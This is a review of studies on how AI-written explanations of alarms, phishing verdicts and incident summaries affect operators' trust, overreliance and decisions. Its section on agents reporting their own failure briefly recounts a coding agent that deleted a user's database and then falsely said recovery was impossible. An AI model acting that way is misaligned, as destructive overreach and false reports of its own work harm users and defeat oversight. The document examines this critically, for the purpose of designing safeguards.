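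Engineers could make conflicts easier to see with a separate program that compares the stated cause with the sensor data. If the explanation gives a pallet as the cause and the camera detects none, the screen could show the mismatch before the explanation. This would catch the error in the case of the plastic wrap in aisle 6, but not in the case where a pallet was present but had not stopped the robot.

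### When people cannot judge the answer

A camera can't confirm or rule out a software fault. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in tasks where people similarly find it hard to tell whether an answer is right. The 162 participants sorted items into one of two categories. They first chose on their own, then saw the choice of a supposed AI system called SAL3 and could change their answer.

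SAL3 actually chose at random. For one group, a program added an explanation that justified whatever SAL3 had picked. These participants adopted SAL3's choice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation. They were also more confident in their final answers and trusted SAL3 more. Their extra confidence had no basis, because following a random choice more often can't improve accuracy on average.

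The explanations were only loosely related to real data, which Sadeghi and colleagues say was enough to produce the effect. A confabulated explanation of a hidden robot fault could work the same way. It would mention real parts and readings, and the operator would have nothing to compare it with.

Even an explanation that contains no information may increase trust. Cabitza and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Eiband and colleagues gave people such "placebic" explanations, and people trusted the system about as much as they did with real ones. This result doesn't show that they followed the system as often.

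*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested how explanations affected people's stated trust in automatic classifiers of very different accuracy. Explanations never raised trust, and they lowered it for the classifier that was right 97% of the time. For the one that was right 76% of the time, trust fell when the explanation did not reflect how the classifier worked. People did not trust the classifier that was right 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it.

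The findings may differ because people could see for themselves how bad this last classifier was. Sadeghi and colleagues expect explanations to matter most when people can't judge the result directly, which would account for both findings. If so, a made-up explanation in the warehouse would do less harm when it concerns a blocked aisle than when it concerns a fault in the navigation software.

#### Stated uncertainty

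If operators can't check an explanation, they at least need to know how likely it is to be wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which information about an AI's uncertainty led to better decisions than its prediction alone. The scouting robot's confidence figure also helped participants decide when to overrule the robot.

Other researchers have had less success. Palod and colleagues cite one study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, and another in which language models often overstated their confidence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested warnings about a language model's answers, including a standing disclaimer and highlights on uncertain passages. According to Marusich and colleagues, the disclaimer tended to help people rely on the right answers, while other measures reduced overreliance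 but slowed people down. Palod and colleagues, however, report that the study found no improvement in appropriate reliance.

A single confidence score is the quickest of these remedies to read, which makes it attractive for an urgent alarm. The score should be based on how often similar explanations turned out to be right, because a language model's own estimate may be too high. It must also vary from case to case, unlike a permanent notice that "AI explanations may contain errors".

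### Language models as simulated readers

Some researchers use language models as both readers and graders of explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain a program's forecasts of weekly electricity use in a household near Paris. The same two models then acted as readers in five tasks and made 2,730 judgements.

In the first task, readers estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. All of them received the forecast and the data behind it. The fairest comparison is between readers who also had the program's error statistics and a list of how much each input had contributed, and readers who had all this plus an explanation. The first group was right 41.7% of the time and the second 39.2% (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.48), so the explanations could have halved the odds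 of a correct answer or raised them by almost half.

Both groups did badly. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 fell in the same range, so a reader who always chose that range would have scored 48%. The readers probably didn't have enough information to answer the question, in which case no explanation of the same information could have helped much.

Lukassen and colleagues report that explanations did not improve accuracy in the other four tasks either. They also report that explanations made readers more confident and that a placebic text had a similar effect, so the added confidence came from the presence of a text rather than its content. The first task provides little support for this effect on confidence. Adding an explanation to the other information raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, and the increase was not significant.

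The last task is the most relevant to alarms because it tested the kind of unfamiliar situation in which anomaly detectors are supposed to sound. The researchers fed the program altered inputs, unlike those it had learned from, and the readers had to recognise which forecasts they shouldn't trust. Explanations made the readers worse at this. The language model wrote a plausible reason for a forecast even when the input made no sense, and the readers seem to have found that reassuring.

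This result is only suggestive. The paper's abstract says that explanations reduce the ability to flag unreliable forecasts, but its introduction says that they "appear to" do so. The result also comes from one household's electricity data and two language models.

There are good reasons to doubt that a language model reads as a person does. It can process a table of numbers about as easily as a paragraph, whereas written explanations are mainly meant to help people who can't. An explanation that adds nothing for GPT-4o might still save an operator half an hour of reading a log. Unlike an operator, a language model also has no other robots to watch, and its "confidence" is only a number in its output.

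The same models wrote and read the explanations, so they might also favour their own text. Lukassen and colleagues had each model read both its own explanations and the other's, and their analysis accounted for which model was reading. This controls for simple favouritism, but not for blind spots that both models share. Lukassen and colleagues also cite research in which language models matched people's conclusions about the broad qualities of explanations but were weaker at checking numbers.

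Simulated readers are still useful for deciding what to test on people. An engineer could try hundreds of explanations of false alarms on a language model and pick out the types it rates as most reassuring. An experiment with operators would then have to test whether those types reassure them too.

### From quiz questions to alarms

These experiments differ most from robot alarms in how often the AI was right. Theta, DeepSeek R1 and SAL3 were each right half the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about students and incomes were right more often. Only 15% of the warehouse detector's alarms are real, so an explanation that makes every alarm more convincing can do harm far more often.

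If a missed failure is three times as bad as a needless trip, a walk to the aisle is justified only if the explanation multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.8. By the same arithmetic, an explanation that makes operators respond more often is worth having only if the percentage-point increase in their response rate to real alarms is at least 1.8 times the increase for false alarms.

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment would pass this test, with increases of 11 and 4.6 points, although the second figure is uncertain. Those in Marusich and colleagues' experiment would fail, because they increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. But operators would probably respond at different rates from these participants. In the chemical-plant experiments, people ignored more alarms when they knew that most were false.

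Kim and colleagues' participants also had more time than operators may have. They spent about a minute on each question, and no robot was standing in an aisle while they read. The evaluators in the field experiment worked in conditions closer to an operator's, because they screened proposals under a high mental load. Hurried operators might check explanations less and believe them more, as those evaluators apparently did. They might also ignore the text and respond only to the alarm sound, in which case the explanation would make no difference, whether good or bad.

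Some of the experiments may exaggerate the danger of wrong or empty explanations. Palod et al. and Sadeghi et al. deliberately chose tasks in which participants couldn't check the answer, whereas an operator can often look at the robot. Better language models might not change the results. Marusich et al. generated the same kinds of explanation with models newer than GPT-4o, compared the texts, and did not expect the new explanations to affect people very differently.

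An operator has to judge both whether the robot has failed and why, whereas a quiz answer is just right or wrong. To measure both judgments, researchers would have to present real and false alarms with both right and wrong causes, and record the operator's decision separately from their diagnosis.

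## Evidence from trained operators and deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online. Security analysts are a closer match for the warehouse operator. They work in security operations centres, where they monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and spend much of their time deciding which alerts are real. The match is imperfect because a suspicious email can wait an hour, whereas a stalled robot blocks the aisle at once, and because analysts, unlike warehouse operators, deal with attackers who try to look harmless.

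### False reassurance from an AI agent

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. When employees report a suspicious email, an analyst has to decide whether it is malicious. Experts reviewed 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported and judged 11 of them (about 12%) to be malicious. That is close to the 15% of the warehouse detector's alarms that are real.

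Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, used these emails to test an AI agent that gives a verdict on each email and a short written justification. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. He had 167 professional analysts judge 25 emails each, in three groups:

- **Control:** the emails came in random order, and the analysts had no help from AI.
- **Blind:** the emails that the agent considered malicious came first, but the analysts did not know this.
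- **Aware:** the order was the same as for the Blind group. The analysts saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open its justification in a text file. Bono told them that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95%.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email and attached a justification that suited a similar harmless one. For example, he paired an email that imitated Microsoft 365 with the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure nothing in the justification obviously conflicted with the email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one false "not malicious" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict.

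The table shows how often analysts called each kind of email malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | "Malicious" | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | "Malicious" | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | "Not malicious" | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | "Not malicious" | 35% | 14% |

The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email without them. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are significant. Analysts missed 46% of the threats when given false reassurance and 17% without it, which would match 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52.

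So these professionals followed a reassuring verdict much more readily than an alarming one. The screeners of health proposals in Lane and colleagues' field experiment showed a similar asymmetry, as they were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject.

However, the Aware analysts still used their own judgment. Among emails with a "not malicious" verdict, they flagged threats almost four times as often as harmless emails, while the control group flagged threats only 2.4 times as often. The two groups were about equally good at telling threats from harmless emails, with a d′ of 1.2 for the Aware group and 1.3 for the control group. The verdict mainly made analysts less willing to call anything malicious.

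That was often the right response. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they should have flagged an email when the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. After a "not malicious" verdict, the chance was 5%. Based on the rates in the table, an Aware analyst would have scored about 18.5 points on the 20 emails with this verdict and a control analyst 15.7, while one who accepted every verdict would have scored 19.

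For every 20 emails, the reassurance prevented about four false flags and added 0.29 missed threats, so it did more harm than good only if a miss was more than about 14 times as bad as a false flag. That seems quite possible for a phishing email that lets an attacker into a company's network. In the warehouse, if a miss were three or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reassurance would do more good than harm, as long as it was right as often as Bono's agent.

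The analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's "malicious" verdicts, as Bono emphasises, but they would have earned more points under his scoring if they had. Accepting all five was worth 16 points, and the Aware analysts earned about 14.5.

#### What the trial says about explanations

The trial can't show whether the written justifications mattered. No group saw the verdicts and their accuracy without the text, and Bono does not report how many analysts opened the text file. He describes the explanations as a significant driver of efficiency, but his data support this only for the verdict, justification and stated accuracy together. For robot alarms, the most important comparison would be between operators who see the text and operators who don't, because it would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score.

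The order of the emails may also have contributed. The Aware analysts saw all the emails with a "malicious" verdict first, then 20 with a "not malicious" verdict. By the time they reached the planted threat, they may have been tired or used to finding nothing. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. However, Bono compares only the Aware and control groups on each kind of email.

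The same problem affects his finding that Aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (His table labels these times as seconds, but they fit the session totals only if they are minutes.) Most of these emails came at the start of the session, when people are still learning the task and probably work more slowly.

### Summaries of real attacks

Microsoft also ran the earlier trials of Security Copilot, a generative AI assistant for security teams. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) describe tests with 147 security professionals and 149 novices. Participants, half of whom had Copilot, investigated two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one in which criminals took over a company's email account. They answered questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right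 response to it, and wrote a summary of the incident.

The table shows the average scores out of 5.

| Task | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding scripts | 3.54 | 3.97 | 2.87 | 3.84 |
| Facts of the incident | 3.15 | 3.13 | 2.88 | 3.59 |
| Choosing a response | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.70 | 3.87 |

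Copilot helped novices with everything, but it helped professionals only to understand the scripts, not to establish the facts or choose a response. If robot operators are similar, failure explanations will help new operators most, and will help experienced ones mainly with unfamiliar material such as raw motor logs.

Professionals also took 26% longer to choose a response with Copilot, after adjustment for accuracy. Edelman and colleagues suggest that this is because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the task was short. Copilot users were 10% to 46% faster on the other tasks, although the 10% gain was not statistically significant.

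Copilot seems to have improved the written summaries more than the decisions. Experts listed 15 key facts for a good summary to include. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 of them on average, 49% more than the 4.67 included by professionals without it. Novices with Copilot included 10.6, more than the professionals, perhaps because more of them pasted in Copilot's own summary, which the rules allowed.

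The researchers used a language model to count the facts but did not have it check for claims with no basis in the record. A summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would have scored the same as one with only the seven correct facts. Microsoft promises "more accurate, actionable reports" in marketing material that cites the 49%, but the trial shows only that the summaries were more complete.

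*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or included factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a language model were easier to read and could save effort.

Users' opinions of Copilot were a poor measure of its benefit. Novices estimated that it saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues point out, however, that many in that group gave up early. Among professionals, 97% wanted Copilot for their next task, even though it improved their accuracy in only one of the three areas.

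Both scenarios were attacks, so the professionals never had to recognise a false alarm. Neither did the participants who watched a robot fail and then read an explanation.

### Showing less data

An assistant can also help operators by selecting the data they need, without stating a cause. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built a program that selects which of an alert's many network measurements to show. The program isn't a language model; it learned from AI-simulated analysts that had practised classifying alerts and requesting more data when needed.

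The researchers tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion-detection system, so the study is weak evidence about professionals. Participants classified four alerts in each of three conditions. They saw all the measurements in the first, saw only those ContextBuddy had selected in the second, and could switch between the two views in the third. Every condition included charts showing how each measurement counted for or against each type of attack.

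| | All data | ContextBuddy's selection | Able to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Correct on the false-alarm case | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |

The researchers describe the improvement in accuracy as 21.1%, but it is 21.1 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. Participants with the selection were more accurate than ContextBuddy itself, which classified correctly 75% of the time, so they did not simply copy its answers.

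The last row is the most relevant to an operator. In each condition, the classifier tended to mistake one of the four alerts for an attack. None of the 13 participants got that alert right when they had all the data, but seven did with ContextBuddy's selection. This was only one alert per condition, though, and the alerts were similar but not identical.

The benefit disappeared when participants could switch between the selection and the full data. Some said they saw the two views as different versions of ContextBuddy and didn't know which to believe when the two conflicted. This condition always came last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

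For the robot in aisle 6, the equivalent screen would show the scanner reading and the camera image and hide the other sensor data until the operator asks for them. All three conditions included explanations, so the results suggest that the choice of data can matter even when the operator also sees an explanation.

#### Control rooms

Control-room operators at chemical plants face a similar problem when one fault sets off many alarms. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without a system that detected anomalies and recommended a procedure. The system used a diagram of causes drawn by experts and a program that had learned by trial and error, not a language model. The researchers recorded response times and accuracy, tracked participants' eyes and heart rates,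 and measured workload with questionnaires.

They conclude that the system improved performance and reduced workload. They are less clear about its effect on situational awareness, meaning how well people understand what the plant is doing and what it will do next. They report an increase in awareness in the abstract, but in the introduction they warn of a possible decrease and of overreliance. Awareness matters because people who follow recommendations without understanding the plant will do well only while the recommendations are right.

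Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues with 32 graduate students, whom they compare to new operators at a nuclear plant. A support system that helped the students identify the right emergency procedure reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Like the formaldehyde experiment, this one tested a recommendation about what to do, not an explanation of what went wrong.

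### What analysts ask a language model

Records from everyday work avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered to try GPT-4 and could use it however they liked within the company's data rules.

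*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that about 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. A typical query might ask what a line of code in an alert does. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer. The researchers conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the project, also says in its statement *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts prefer evidence and context.

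This may be partly because GPT-4 could not have made the decisions. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it whether a customer was under attack. A model connected to the alerts, like the one that writes the warehouse operator's two sentences, might get very different questions.

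The analysts also chose when to ask, whereas a failure explanation appears whether or not the operator wants it, and may arrive before the operator has formed an opinion. An analyst who asks "What does this command do?" has already decided what to look at, so a wrong answer can mislead them about that one piece of evidence. A wrong explanation on an alarm screen can determine which evidence the operator looks at.

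The study covers what analysts asked GPT-4, but not whether its answers were right or whether anyone acted on a wrong one. A few people sent a large share of the queries, so the percentages may describe them better than the average analyst.

### What analysts say about the risks

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 security operations centres between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used language models. When asked to rate five risks, they rated overreliance highest in almost every interview.

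Their main worry was that a model would lead them to overlook a real attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most thought language models should lean towards false alarms, because a person can review and discard a false alarm. Bono's results suggest they have reason to worry about reassurance from a model.

A few people admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said a team could skip one review because the tool had worked well, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

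Many interviewees wanted a model to give its reasons and sources so they could verify its conclusions. Others doubted this would help, because cited sources aren't always reliable and a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, which would mean that the novices who gained most from Copilot are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

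A missing record can lead to a wrong explanation. In one example, a language model kept flagging a company's nightly backups as data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. It described the transfers correctly but did not have the backup schedule. A robot's log has the same kind of gap if it omits the forklift timetable or the day the cleaners polish the floor.

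Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in logs, but they record opinions. Thurner and colleagues introduced overreliance as a risk before asking for ratings, and people may be reluctant to admit how often they skip a check.

### Corrections in a network operations centre

A log of how often operators correct a language model might be a more objective measure of their trust. Vieyra's forum post *LLMs in Network Operations* gives such figures for a centre that monitors faults in a telecommunications network. The centre used a system of fixed rules and a language model to diagnose faults, and operators could also ask it questions through WhatsApp.

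Of 4,485 feedback records, only 65 (1.4%) were corrections by a person. The system created the rest automatically when it closed a case. Vieyra suggests that operators trusted the diagnoses even in doubtful cases, possibly because the screen didn't clearly show the system's confidence.

The figures don't establish this, because an automatic record does not show whether anyone read the diagnosis. Operators accepted nearly all the diagnoses if they read all 4,485, but rejected most of what they read if they read only 100. They may also have made few corrections because the diagnoses were good, because correcting them took too long, or because they ignored the text and fixed the fault their own way. The post is also a single practitioner's account, and it carries an automated rejection notice from the forum under its rule against text written with language models.

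Vieyra's other observation is more useful and doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The system treated a diagnosis as good if the fault was resolved within 150 hours. If an operator corrected a wrong diagnosis and then repaired the fault quickly, the system would still credit the original diagnosis. Vieyra reports that the two kinds of feedback disagreed in about 23% of power faults and suggests this as a possible reason.

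A warehouse could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the explanation gives a pallet as the cause, but the technician finds a jammed wheel and frees it in five minutes. If the company judges explanations by how soon the robot moves again, the pallet explanation will look excellent. To judge it properly, the company needs the technician to record the cause they found, ideally before they read the explanation.

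### When an agent reports its own failure

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's database. It then reportedly told the user that recovery was impossible, although it was possible.

The deletion and the false statement were separate errors that need different safeguards. Limits on what the agent can do without permission might have prevented the deletion, but they would not have addressed the false statement. If the user had believed it and not tried to restore the data, a temporary loss could have become permanent. The best protection against such a statement is a source of information that does not depend on the agent, such as a list of backups.

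A failure explanation for a robot could go wrong in the same way. "The motor has burned out and needs replacing" may lead an operator to take a robot out of service when a restart would have fixed it. Most experiments on failure explanations test whether people can name the cause, but a wrong statement about what can still be done may do more harm than a mistake about the cause.

One case shows that this can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often. The case became known because the statement turned out to be false, whereas a user who believed a similar statement and gave up would have had no reason to complain.

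### Alarms that nobody reviews

Dismissed alarms create the same gap in an operator's records. An operator who makes an unnecessary trip to aisle 6 learns that the alarm was false, but wrongly dismissing an alarm may leave no record of the mistake.

Suppose the warehouse operator from the earlier example follows the text with a likelihood ratio of 4. Out of 585 alarms, the operator responds to 171 and finds a fault in 72 of them. The company will have records of these 171 trips and their results, but no record that 18 of the 414 dismissed alarms were real.

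A worse explanation can make the records look better. If a model writes "real fault" for only the 30 most obvious failures and 10 of the false alarms, the operator will find a fault on three trips out of four. A manager would see far fewer wasted trips than before, but the operator would have dismissed 60 real failures because the explanation gave a harmless cause.

Some systems remove the operator from these cases. At the time of Bono's trial, Microsoft's product closed the emails the agent judged harmless, so analysts never saw them. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that about 83% of this gain came from not reading the closed emails. The estimate assumes the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on his 93 emails. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, and 20% of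 reported emails are malicious, the estimate falls to 3.1 times.

Bono argues that there is little point in having analysts review the closed emails, because they tend to agree with the agent. By a rough calculation from his own figures, if 12% of reported emails are malicious and the agent catches 80% of them, it will close about 24 malicious emails for every 1,000 that employees report. Analysts who reviewed all the closed emails at the Aware group's pace would catch about 13 of these 24, but they would need around 26 hours and would wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. A company can decide whether two hours per threat is worthwhile only if it knows how many threats the agent closes.

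To find out how many dismissed alarms were real, someone has to check a random sample of them. This is feasible, since Bono reports that Microsoft measures the agent's accuracy on large random samples. In the warehouse example, about one dismissed alarm in 23 is real, so 100 checks would find about four. The checks have to happen soon after the alarm, while the robot is still in the same state, and the checker should not see the explanation first. Otherwise the explanation that led the operator to dismiss the alarm could mislead the checker too.
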